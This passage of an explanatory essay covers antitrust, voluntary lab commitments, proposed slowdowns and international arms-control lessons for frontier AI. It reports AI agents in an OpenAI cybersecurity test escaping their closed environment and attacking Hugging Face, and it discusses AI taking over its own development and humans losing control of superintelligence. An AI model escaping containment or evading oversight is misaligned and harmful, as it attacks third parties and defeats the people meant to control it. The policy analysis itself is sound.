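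The government wanted Google to sell its browser, Chrome. Judge Mehta refused to order the sale in September 2025, partly because Google had not used Chrome to impose the illegal contracts. He banned exclusive contracts for distributing Google's search engine, Chrome and its AI app, Gemini, and ordered Google to share some of its search data with qualified competitors. Google can still pay to be the default. Both sides appealed early in 2026.

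The first remedy came almost five years after the lawsuit began, and OpenAI had released ChatGPT in the meantime. Mehta chose milder measures partly because he thought AI companies had become serious competitors to Google. He included Gemini in the ban so that Google could not win the AI market with the kind of contracts that had protected it in search.

A lawsuit this long can do little about a seven-week lead in frontier models. It is better suited to restraining a company that has led its market for many years, as Google has in search. An AI company that used a two-year lead to shut out its rivals might succeed before the trial started.

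### Faster rules in Europe and Britain

The European Union's Digital Markets Act is meant to avoid this delay. It imposes duties in advance on very large platforms, called gatekeepers, so the European Commission does not have to prove abuse each time. In January 2026 the Commission began to specify how Google must open Android features to rival AI services and share search data with competitors. The Act allows six months for this procedure.

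The Commission can also order temporary measures under ordinary competition law. In December 2025 it opened a case about Meta's decision to bar rival AI chatbots from WhatsApp. Two months later it told Meta that it intended to order the company to let the chatbots back in during the investigation.

In Britain, the CMA can write special rules for a company it gives "strategic market status". It gave Google this status in search in October 2025, after a nine-month investigation. The decision covers the AI summaries in search results but not the Gemini assistant. In January 2026 the CMA proposed letting publishers keep their articles out of those summaries without disappearing from ordinary results.

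Korinek and Vipra doubt that the Digital Markets Act is fast enough for AI, because a company must meet the criteria for three years before it counts as a gatekeeper. Google and Meta are already gatekeepers, but a newer company such as OpenAI could become dominant before the rules applied to it. Europe's bargaining position is also weak, since it has no leading lab of its own and Google and Anthropic both delayed releasing early models there.

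### Remedies aimed at the causes of concentration

Korinek and Vipra match their remedies to the forces that might tip the market toward monopoly. If the leading company benefits from its users' data, regulators could make it share the data, or they could fund public collections that anyone can use to train models. Sharing conflicts with European privacy law, which restricts transfers of personal data between companies. Regulators could instead forbid a company from using data from one of its businesses to train models in another.

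If customers stay with the leading company out of habit, common technical standards would make it easier to leave, because a business could switch models without rewriting its software. Flat subscription fees also discourage people from paying for a second chatbot, so Korinek and Vipra suggest services that offer several companies' models for one fee.

The hardest case is a lab that uses its best model to build the next one. Korinek and Vipra would require such a lab to share its research results and give outsiders prompt access to its most capable tools. This would make the leader's advantage less likely to keep growing, but it would also help every competitor build more dangerous systems. Korinek and Vipra accept that safety concerns might rule out the requirement.

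For companies that own several stages of production, they recommend stronger powers to block acquisitions before they happen, because a buyer can copy a start-up's secrets before a court undoes the deal. They would also examine investments and exclusive contracts that give a large company influence without a merger. They suggest borrowing from American electricity law, which requires suppliers to charge similar customers the same price for similar service. Under such a rule, OpenAI would have had to justify to someone outside the company its decision to cut off Cursor.

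An earlier version of their paper, *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023), goes further and proposes regulating the most advanced developers much like public utilities, with standards for price, quality, safety and equal access. This would leave the monopoly in place but put an outside check on it, which Pettit's account of domination requires. It would work badly if the monopolist captured its regulator, a danger Vipra and Korinek also discuss.

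### Whether breaking up leaders would intensify a race

The main objection to splitting up a leading lab is that it would add another competitor to the race, and adding competitors made disaster more likely in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Vipra and Korinek note that developers in a concentrated market may give more weight to the risks, because competition pushes them to release products quickly and spend less on safety. In the later paper, Korinek and Vipra say that governments may eventually have to give up some competition to keep people safe.

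Others worry that breaking up a company would help foreign rivals. Suppose an American company has 40 units of compute and the strongest foreign lab has 25. If a court divides the American company equally, each half has 20 and the foreign lab becomes the largest. The country still has 40 units, now split between two independent research programmes, so it loses only if concentrating compute matters more than trying different ideas. That may well be true of training very large models, but it is less clearly true of finding new methods, where competition often helps.

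Both objections apply much more to splitting a lab than to separating it from other businesses. If a company had to sell its data centres but kept its lab, the number of labs would stay the same, and the data centres' new owner would have less reason to shut out the lab's competitors. The objections also do not apply to a ban on exclusive contracts. A government could therefore reduce a leader's power over other companies without adding another lab to the race, although easier access to compute might help some of those companies catch up.

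### Promises by single companies

OpenAI promised in its 2018 charter to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building AGI first, and to start helping that project instead. The charter gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

If OpenAI kept this promise, it would end a race just when racing would be most dangerous. But OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival shares its values, takes enough care and is close enough to success. A company that has spent billions of dollars competing can easily find a reason to decide that a rival fails one of these tests. OpenAI has continued to compete with all its main rivals, even as several of them said they were close to automating AI research.

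Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a different kind of promise in 2020, the Windfall Clause. A company would commit in advance to give away a large part of any extreme profits, such as profits above 1 per cent of world output. World output is about $100 trillion, so that threshold would be about $1 trillion a year. If the clause took 20 per cent of profits above the threshold, a company that made $2 trillion would give away $200 billion.

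Such a promise costs a company little to make while extreme profits are unlikely. It also makes losing the race less bad for everyone else, which should make them less willing to take risks to win. But it would not stop domination, because the people who received the money would gain no control over the company. It would also have to be enforced against a company rich enough to fight almost any court case.

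OpenAI once had a similar arrangement. Korinek and Vipra describe how it capped its investors' returns, reportedly at 100 times the stake for Microsoft's first $1 billion, and promised the rest to its non-profit parent. In 2025 OpenAI replaced the caps with ordinary shares and left the non-profit with a minority stake. The promise cost investors more as the company became more valuable, and OpenAI needed their money.

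Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed the company to pause development if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. Anthropic removed that commitment in February 2026. Under the new policy, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

If a lab with a short lead paused alone, it would lose that lead, and a less cautious developer would still build the dangerous capability. The lab can therefore argue that keeping a promise to pause would be pointless. This argument is most persuasive when the race is close, which is also when the promise is most needed. Anthropic could also release itself from its promise without anyone else's consent.

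Companies do sometimes pause on their own. In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test escaped from their closed environment and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, according to *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight. OpenAI then briefly paused part of its training, but it did so after a public failure, when continuing could have caused another. Neither that pause nor Anthropic's retreat shows that a company would stop for a year because of a danger that had not yet appeared.

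In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, still promises that the company will stop if it comes to believe that nobody can build AI safely. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, sees no explanation of why Amodei expects to notice if that were the case.

### The employees' letter

If promises fail because they bind only one competitor, the obvious answer is for all competitors to make them together. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped, employees of the leading labs published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support international work on technical and governmental tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*.

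More than 1,200 people soon signed, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, according to Fortune (2026). In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi noted that OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement as companies.

The statement doesn't commit anyone to slowing down. The signatories want the means to slow down if it becomes necessary, and they leave open who would decide when it is. This probably helps explain why so many senior people at competing companies could sign it. Tools for checking on other labs would still be valuable, because a lab in a trust dilemma will hold back only if it can see that its rivals are holding back too.

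### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September Amodei went further and called for slower progress. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues for this because AI had begun to speed up its own development, and because the escape of OpenAI's agents suggested that a more capable group of agents could cause catastrophic damage within a year. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He now argues that even an extra year or two for research on current models could greatly reduce the risk.

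His plan has three steps. First, each lab would give outside evaluators the same kind of continuing access that employees have, so they could check whether the lab kept its commitments. Then labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step.

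Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the industry needed to pace itself and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk replied, "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan. Trump rejected a slowdown. The Chinese newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to preserve Washington's "monopolistic hegemony" in AI, as quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

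Some critics wanted a slower race but objected to Anthropic proposing it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He does not think the industry should police itself. Anthropic's stake in the outcome is a good reason to give the decision to someone else, but it doesn't settle whether slowing down is wise.

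By late September OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had been discussing safety together for several weeks. The talks seemed to be about cooperating on safety rather than agreeing to slow down, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure*.

In November Amodei wrote that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. But thezvi says that the labs have not let evaluators see everything employees can, because the labs have trade secrets to protect. An evaluator with partial access can still find problems, but is less able to rule out a hidden training run, and competitors would most need to know that there wasn't one before they slowed down.

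Amodei also proposed principles for a law, including audits, evaluators, limits on the pace of progress, and "speed limits" to stop AI from completely taking over its own development. He still rejects a pause, partly because he fears authoritarian states would build the technology first.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, have an internal team check that the monitoring worked, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and make an independent board committee responsible for fixing any problems.

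The accord is voluntary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it names no common auditor or testing method, so each company can choose its own. The companies did agree to meet regularly to develop standards, and they accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*.

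None of this requires anyone to develop AI more slowly. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." But the accord covers more companies, including Meta and Nvidia, than Amodei's first step did. If the companies' auditors are independent and publish their findings, outsiders will be able to compare labs that now mostly assess themselves.

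By the start of December, neither the accord nor Amodei's essays had produced a public agreement among the labs to limit the pace of development.

### Why an agreement to slow down may be a cartel

Suppose three labs each spend $10 billion a year on improving their models, because any lab that stopped would lose customers to the other two. If they agree to halve the pace, each spends $5 billion. Customers keep paying because they have no better model to switch to. Each lab saves $5 billion a year, even if it does no safety work.

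A court would have reason to be suspicious of an agreement to slow AI development. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements as illegal in themselves, including those that only fix prices or limit output. They judge others by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court could see a slowdown agreement as a limit on output. If the court saw it as nothing more than that, a safety justification would probably not make it legal.

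The Supreme Court rejected a safety argument of this kind in 1978. A society of professional engineers had barred its members from competing on price, claiming that cheap work would lead to dangerous buildings. The court ruled that the law does not let competitors decide for themselves that competition is harmful. AI labs could say their case is different because their product could endanger everyone, but they would still be asking a judge to accept less competition for the sake of safety.

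Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield examined the same conflict in *AI & Antitrust* (2021), mainly under European law. European law bans agreements that restrict competition but exempts some that bring wider benefits. To qualify, companies must show that consumers get a fair share of those benefits, that the restriction is necessary, and that substantial competition remains. Hua and Belfield found that several proposals for cooperation between labs could cause legal trouble, including OpenAI's promise to stop competing and help a rival. They thought careful design could reduce the risk.

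### Safer forms of cooperation

Labs face much less legal risk when they share technical information about dangers but decide separately what to build and when. In 2014 the American competition authorities said that companies could generally share information about cyberattacks, provided they did not exchange prices, output or business plans. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* calls this a useful model for warnings about AI but says it probably does not cover agreements on the pace of development or the timing of releases.

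Joint research is also relatively safe. Holland & Knight contrast labs that promise to slow down together with labs that jointly fund safety research but each set their own timetables. A federal law on joint research gives the second group some protection. Companies can also describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it would sue, though a favourable answer would not necessarily stop a state or a customer from suing.

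The surest way to slow every lab without a cartel is for a government to require it. Competitors may lawfully lobby for such a rule, so the employees' request to Washington is legally safer than a private agreement. Legislation also takes longer, so Amodei wants companies to develop standards together while legislators work.

### Requests for an exemption

Amodei acknowledged that some of the coordination he wanted would need government mediation or a waiver of antitrust law. OpenAI said that its safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind needed no waiver. Its policy chief, Chris Lehane, compared the talks to safety cooperation between aviation companies, as TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* reported. The two positions are compatible, because antitrust law may allow companies to share warnings but not to slow down together.

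*Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by October AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for an antitrust exemption broad enough to cover a coordinated slowdown. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, replied that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". The head of the Justice Department's antitrust division thought existing law was flexible enough for safety work, but offered to meet any lab with a specific concern.

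Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed a much narrower exemption, which would let companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to steal their data. It would not permit a joint slowdown. Bloomberg reported that the proposal had become part of the annual defence bill. Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* reported that in late November lawmakers still hoped to pass that bill by the end of the year.

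The authorities have also left companies without general guidance on cooperating with competitors. They withdrew their guidelines in December 2024 and asked for comments on new ones in early 2026, but had issued no replacement by July. A cautious lawyer may therefore advise a lab against cooperation that a court would allow.

### Whether safety agreements protect incumbents

Smaller companies fear that the leaders will use safety rules to keep them out. If the required audits cost $20 million a year, they would take 0.1 per cent of the revenue of a company that earns $20 billion, but half the revenue of a start-up that earns $40 million. A rule that applied only to the most capable models would spare most small companies, though it would still add to the cost of joining the leaders.

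The companies that write a standard may also favour themselves. *The "Safety" Cartel*, published in the newsletter aicentral, notes that a lab that helps decide when a model is safe enough to release gains influence over its competitors' releases. Its example is Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic let selected partners use an unreleased model to look for weaknesses in important software. Restricting such a model may well be prudent, since criminals could use it too, but the restriction also gives the partners a tool that their competitors cannot buy.

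A slowdown could protect the leader even if everyone obeyed the same rule. Suppose the leader scores 100 on some measure, the follower scores 90, and both gain 20 points a year, so the follower is six months behind. If a rule limits both to 10 points a year, the gap stays at 10 points, but the follower is now a year behind. If the limit applies only above 100, the follower gains 10 points in six months while the leader gains 5, which halves the gap. The second rule restrains the most dangerous models just as much but protects the leader less.

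Amodei says that coordinated pacing would let labs do safety work without losing their commercial advantage. Keeping that advantage makes it easier for a leader to agree, but it also worries the leader's competitors. They would have less to fear if a public authority set the limit, if outside evaluators confirmed that the labs were using the time for safety, and if the limit expired unless the authority renewed it. An agreement that the leading labs wrote and enforced themselves would have none of these checks and would give those labs a reason to keep the limit after the danger had passed.

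## Shared understandings between leading states

A government can order the labs on its territory to slow down, but nobody can order both the United States and China to do so. The two countries will restrain themselves only if each expects to lose more by breaking an understanding than by keeping it.

### Treaties, norms and tacit understandings

A treaty is a written agreement that binds states under international law. It can set exact limits, specify how to count the restricted items, and let each side inspect the other. But no court can make a great power comply, and most arms control treaties let a party withdraw after giving notice.

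A declared norm is a public statement of what a state will or won't do. In November 2024, for example, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Such statements usually come without inspections. A state that breaks one mainly damages its reputation, and only if the violation is discovered.

States can also restrain each other without stating any terms. The economist Thomas Schelling analysed these tacit understandings in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). During the Korean War, the United States did not bomb China's bases in Manchuria and China did not attack American bases in Japan, although they had signed no agreement. Schelling pointed out that enemies can arrive at "no gas" without talking, whereas a rule that allowed some gas would require them to settle how much, where and against whom.

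A tacit understanding works best for conduct that both sides can see and that has an obvious stopping point. It might keep two countries from using AI to shut down each other's power grids. It could hardly limit the size of training runs, which would need a treaty, because no particular size stands out and other countries can't easily see how large a run is. A norm can cover hidden conduct, but it will mostly restrain governments that already wanted to comply.

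### When repetition sustains restraint

In the one-round race game with a moderate cost of disaster, each state gets 50 if both pause, 80 if it races alone and 27.5 if both race, so both race. If they play repeatedly, a state that breaks the deal today can expect its rival to race from then on. Suppose each state values every period at δ times the one before. Keeping the deal is then at least as good as breaking it if

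50 / (1 − δ) ≥ 80 + 27.5·δ / (1 − δ)

which simplifies to δ ≥ 30/52.5, or about 0.57. The 30 is what the cheat gains before its rival responds, and the 52.5 is how far its payoff drops afterwards.

If cheating stays hidden for k periods, the cheating state collects 80 in each of them, and the condition becomes δ^k ≥ 0.57. δ must then be at least 0.76 for two periods and 0.87 for four. δ also has to reflect the chance that the relationship ends. If a government would otherwise value the next period at 0.9 but sees a 20 per cent chance of losing office before then, its δ is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. It would keep a deal if its rival could detect cheating within one period, but not if detection took two.

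All this assumes that the victim can still respond. If cheating brings permanent dominance, the cheat gets 80 in every period instead of 50, and no amount of patience makes it keep the deal. Now suppose that one period of cheating has a probability p of bringing dominance, and that the rival otherwise finds out and races. The condition is then

δ × (1 − p) ≥ 0.57

When δ, which measures the states' patience, is 0.9, the deal holds only if p is below about 37 per cent. If p is above 43 per cent, the deal fails no matter how patient the states are.

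An agreement on AI therefore needs to expose cheating early and set its limits well short of a decisive lead. If states need four months to discover a breach and six more to restart their own halted programmes, the limits must keep every state more than ten months from a decisive lead, so that the others can respond in time.

The side that stops also needs assurance, since pausing while the other races is the worst outcome in the game, with a payoff of −10. It could keep its chips and staff together so that it can restart quickly. It could also stop in small steps and wait for its rival to match each one, so that cheating at any step gains little. Schelling recommended dividing large bargains this way when neither side trusts the other.

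The punishment for cheating need not last forever. If it did, one false alarm from inspectors would destroy the agreement. The cheating state loses 22.5 in each period of joint racing compared with keeping the deal. If δ is 0.9, two such periods lose it about 38 at present value, more than the 30 it gained by cheating, so the states could race for two periods and then return to the deal. With AI, however, they would return with more dangerous systems than before.

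### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented the US plan for atomic energy to the United Nations. Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage all dangerous operations, from uranium mines to the plants that made material for bombs.

Most of this came from an earlier report by a group under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, who doubted that inspectors could keep watch over competing national programmes. If the authority alone could run such a plant, any national plant would be a breach, and inspectors would not have to work out its purpose. The report also proposed spreading the authority's plants among several countries, so that no state could gain a great advantage by seizing those on its own soil.

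The United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on who would take the first risk. The United States would stop making bombs and give up its stock only once the control system was working, by which time the Soviet Union would have opened its territory to inspectors and abandoned its own bomb project. Baruch also insisted that no state could use its veto in the Security Council to escape punishment. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that states first ban atomic weapons and destroy the existing ones within three months. They would work out controls afterwards, and the veto would stay.

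A UN commission approved the American plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further because the Soviet Union could block it in the Security Council. A fairer order of steps might not have saved it, since Stalin was determined to have a bomb, but the plan gave him little reason to reconsider. Even after handing over its bombs, the United States would have been the only country that knew how to make them, and could have rebuilt its monopoly before any other country had a weapon.

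### The Washington Naval Treaty

The naval treaty that the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed in Washington in 1922 restrained its members for a time. It limited their total tonnage of battleships and battlecruisers in the ratio 5 : 5 : 3 : 1.75 : 1.75. They scrapped many of these ships and agreed, with a few exceptions, to build no new ones for ten years.

Japan accepted a smaller fleet partly because the United States and Britain promised not to build new fortifications on most of their islands in the western Pacific. A navy 60 per cent as large as the American one could still be the strongest near Japan if the Americans had no good base there. The promise reassured the weaker side without requiring it to match the leader's fleet.

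The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 had no inspectors. Governments told one another what they were building, and naval attachés and journalists could see much of it, because a battleship spent years in a shipyard. The weight of a finished ship was easier to hide, and Italy and Japan both built cruisers heavier than the treaty allowed. Competition also shifted to cruisers because the treaty limited their individual size but not their number. A second agreement in 1930 limited their total tonnage.

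Japan gave notice in December 1934 and left the treaty two years later. Many of its naval officers had always resented the lower ratio, and after conquering Manchuria the government wanted to act freely in China. Better inspections would not have prevented the withdrawal, because Japan left openly. But the notice period and the slowness of shipbuilding gave the other navies time to respond, so Japan did not gain immediate dominance by leaving.

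### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to defend their whole territories against each other's missiles. If either had built a defence that worked, it could have attacked without fearing retaliation. The treaty allowed each country two sites with up to 100 interceptors at each, and a 1974 protocol reduced this to one site. Each country had thousands of warheads, so a state that secretly doubled its interceptors would still have been far from safe.

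The two sides checked on each other mainly with satellites. They promised not to interfere with each other's satellites or hide anything from them, and set up a joint commission to discuss suspicions. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outwards, and this one was far inland. The Soviet government admitted the breach in 1989 and agreed to take the radar down. The United States had complained for six years but stayed in the treaty, which it could safely do because one radar did not amount to a national missile defence.

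The treaty lasted 30 years. In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave the required six months' notice, saying that the United States needed defences against countries such as North Korea and Iran. Neither had signed the treaty, so Russia could not have removed this reason by complying. Russia's economy was also too weak for an arms race, so it had little means of punishing the United States for leaving. An agreement between the United States and China could end the same way if a third country became a threat or one of the two became too weak to punish the other.

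### What inspectors could check in AI

Most proposals for verifying an AI agreement start with chips, because few companies can make advanced ones and training the largest models takes many of them. Governments can already use satellites to find large data centres. They can also track electricity use, follow shipments and talk to whistleblowers. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each needing about 1.4 kilowatts including cooling, draws about 140 megawatts, as much as a large town.

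Small clusters are much harder to find. The 2,000 or so chips that DeepSeek used to train V3 would need under 3 megawatts by the same calculation, and the training took less than two months, so inspectors who visited twice a year could easily miss it.

Yonadav Shavit, in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), proposed making chips keep records. Each chip would periodically store a fingerprint of the model it was training, a short code that changes if the model changes but does not reveal the model. The developer would keep a full record of the training run. Inspectors could then take a sample of chips, check that the fingerprints matched the record, and recompute parts of the run to confirm that the record was true. An occasional visit would provide evidence about the whole period since the last one.

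A sample can be small. Suppose a forbidden run uses 20,000 of a country's million registered chips. If inspectors examine 200 chips at random, the chance that they pick at least one of the 20,000 is

1 − 0.98^200 ≈ 0.98, or 98 per cent.

A run on 2,000 chips would escape the same inspection about two times in three. The method also works only for registered chips, so inspectors would have to track chips from the factory onwards and account for those already sold.

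Much of the technology for verifying AI agreements does not yet exist in a form that rival governments could trust. Mauricio Baker and colleagues concluded in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that states could eventually combine several largely independent checks, including security features built into chips, monitoring devices attached to them, and programmes for whistleblowers. Many of these devices still had to be built or tested against determined cheating. At present, inspectors could probably confirm that a country had not built a giant new data centre, but not what all its existing chips were computing.

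Limits on computing power also become less effective over time. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, the rate Cunningham and colleagues use, a model that takes 30,000 chips this year would take 10,000 next year and about 1,100 after three years. The parties would have to keep lowering the limit, and eventually the clusters it covered would be too small to find. Limits on what a model can do would avoid this, but they would depend on tests that are still imprecise.

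AI might eventually make verification easier. Rendall and colleagues suggest that advanced systems could help monitor arms control agreements and let states make commitments they could not later break. An AI inspector could in principle study a rival's secret models and report only whether they complied. But each government would have to be sure the other had not tampered with the inspector, and nobody can yet examine a large model well enough to rule out tampering.

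### Building the system together

States could also avoid a race by developing the most powerful systems in a joint project. A 2023 proposal for a Multinational AGI Consortium would have one international body build the most advanced AI and ban such work everywhere else. As with the Baruch Plan, the parties would need to determine only whether anyone outside that body has a project, which is simpler than determining what a project is for. They would still have to search the rest of the world for hidden projects.

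In 2025, Will MacAskill and Rose Hadshar suggested Intelsat as a looser model. The United States and its allies founded it in 1964 to run a shared network of communications satellites. Votes were tied to each member's investment. The United States had the best technology and started with a majority, but its share fell as other countries used the network more. The other members got a part of the system instead of having to build a rival one. But the Soviet Union stayed outside and set up its own network, so Intelsat is a better precedent for a project among allies than for one between the United States and China.

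A successful joint project would put the world's most powerful AI in one place. Whoever controlled that AI might dominate everyone else, including the states that had funded the project.

Realists such as Waltz contrast anarchy with hierarchy, where a single authority stands above the states. In *Bounding Power* (2007), the political scientist Daniel Deudney argues that both are dangerous, since nothing stops your neighbours in anarchy, or your ruler in hierarchy, from attacking you. His alternative, which draws on the same republican tradition as Pettit's work, is "negarchy", in which states bind one another through shared institutions that none of them controls. Unlike balancing, binding means accepting restraints in return for the same restraints on one's rivals.

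Deudney's main example is the American union from 1787 to the Civil War. The states gave up the right to make war on one another, but they kept militias and divided the central government so that it could not easily rule them. He and Devanshu Singh applied the idea to superintelligence in a 2024 article, *Bounding Superpowers*.

In a joint AI project, binding would mean that each member could stop the system but none could direct it alone. The largest training runs might need approval from both the US and Chinese governments. Each government could then check the other without relying on its goodwill.

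The American example also shows how binding can fail. The union broke down over slavery in 1861, and the central government came out of the Civil War much stronger than its founders had intended. A union of two would also deadlock whenever its members disagreed, whereas thirteen states of different sizes could form shifting majorities. The members would have to bind the AI as well as each other. Rendall and colleagues point out that a state with superintelligence could turn anarchy into hierarchy, but that if people lost control of the AI, it might end up at the top of that hierarchy.

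### Why a majority might refuse to outgrow the rest

In an essay for Forethought, Tom Davidson considers one reason even potential winners might want a rule against domination. If 100 parties had equal shares of the world economy and growth fed on itself, 51 of them could form a trading bloc and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. If the process continued, the group would shrink to 14, 8, 5, 3 and finally 2. If they foresaw this, all 100 might prefer to forbid the first step.

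The argument is strongest before anyone knows who will be in the first bloc. Suppose chance decides who stays in at each stage. Every party then has a 2 per cent chance of ending up with half the world and a 98 per cent chance of almost nothing. Its expected share is the 1 per cent it already has, so a party that dislikes large risks should prefer the rule.

A party already among the 51 has a 2 in 51 chance, which gives it an average share of almost 2 per cent. If it cares only about its average share, it should go ahead. It will refuse only if it values security more, as it would if it valued each doubling of its wealth equally.

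Davidson gives four replies to the argument:

- The bloc may accept the risk, as people who stage coups do, although they too set a precedent that others could use against them.
- A shared ideology, such as democracy, may hold the bloc together. Its members could reasonably expect that no smaller group would find an equally inspiring cause that left the others out.
- Members may use AI to make commitments never to split again.
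- The bloc may be a single country, whose government can stop 51 per cent of its own economy from breaking away.

He finds the replies about ideology and government most convincing. The reply about commitments supports the other side equally well, because if 51 parties can bind themselves never to split, all 100 could use the same technology to bind themselves never to let a faction outgrow the rest.

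The reply about government is strong against the worry that a country would break up. But the greater danger within a country is that a small group will take over the government, and a state that has outgrown the world would be a much larger prize for such a group. America's allies have the best reason to take the precedent seriously, because they would help to form the majority and could be the next to fall behind.

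### The US–China dialogue

During Donald Trump's visit to China in May 2026, he and Xi agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led the first round in the United States in September. Xi then made a state visit to Washington, after which both governments published what they had agreed.

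*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical accounts from the White House and China. According to both, the two countries set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and agreed to create a channel for communicating about incidents. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026", and China "in November 2026".

The White House also called the subject "Super Intelligence", Trump's new name for AI, and said the leaders had agreed to use the term. China kept using "AI". Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reported that China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording but did not confirm Trump's claim that Xi seemed to like the term. The difference matters little as long as the Americans use the new name for all AI.

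China and the United States differ more over who else should take part. A Chinese spokesman said the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Trump says he opposes any "globalist regulation" of the technology.

#### The incident channel

The published terms do not define an incident. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, suggests that one likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. He adds that both governments would first need to require their own companies to report serious incidents to them. They would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other.

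*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by 玉渊谭天, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, proposes an agenda for the November AI dialogue between China and the United States. The two sides would first agree on what counts as a major risk, then settle which incidents they must report, how quickly, and what happens if one of them fails to. A deadline would let each side tell whether the other had kept its word. The commentary also calls for more countries to have a voice.

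The channel could help most after an accident that looks like an attack. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche asks how either government would convince the other that runaway agents in its infrastructure were not a deliberate attack. A phone call might not be enough, since an attacker could also claim that its agents had escaped. The claim would be easier to believe if the government making it sent the agents' records and helped shut the agents down.

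In 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other at once of any accident that risked setting off a nuclear weapon. But a communication channel is useful only if the other side answers, and in February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

#### The Shenzhen meeting

On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the US and China to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he also warned against illusions about the two countries' differences. Six days later, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent abroad.

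Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese account, they promised more cooperation on AI and an action plan for stable relations. The United States had not yet published its own account when NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* appeared. Xi told Trump that they should ensure AI "remains under human control", according to a Xinhua report quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

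The next day Bessent went further, telling CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. The understanding covers much more than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, but it is less definite because its terms come from one participant's interview.

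TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reported that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the agreement. Compliance would be very hard to check from outside, because a commander who approves hundreds of an AI system's recommendations an hour is "involved", and a foreign observer could not tell how carefully he had read them. The temptation to automate may also be strongest for a state that is falling behind. Rendall and colleagues mention the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating the decision to launch nuclear weapons.

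None of this limits how fast either country develops AI. Bessent said the military understanding would not affect the competition and American labs needed to keep their lead. The channel would rely on each side to report its own accidents, so it would do little to reveal a secret project. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

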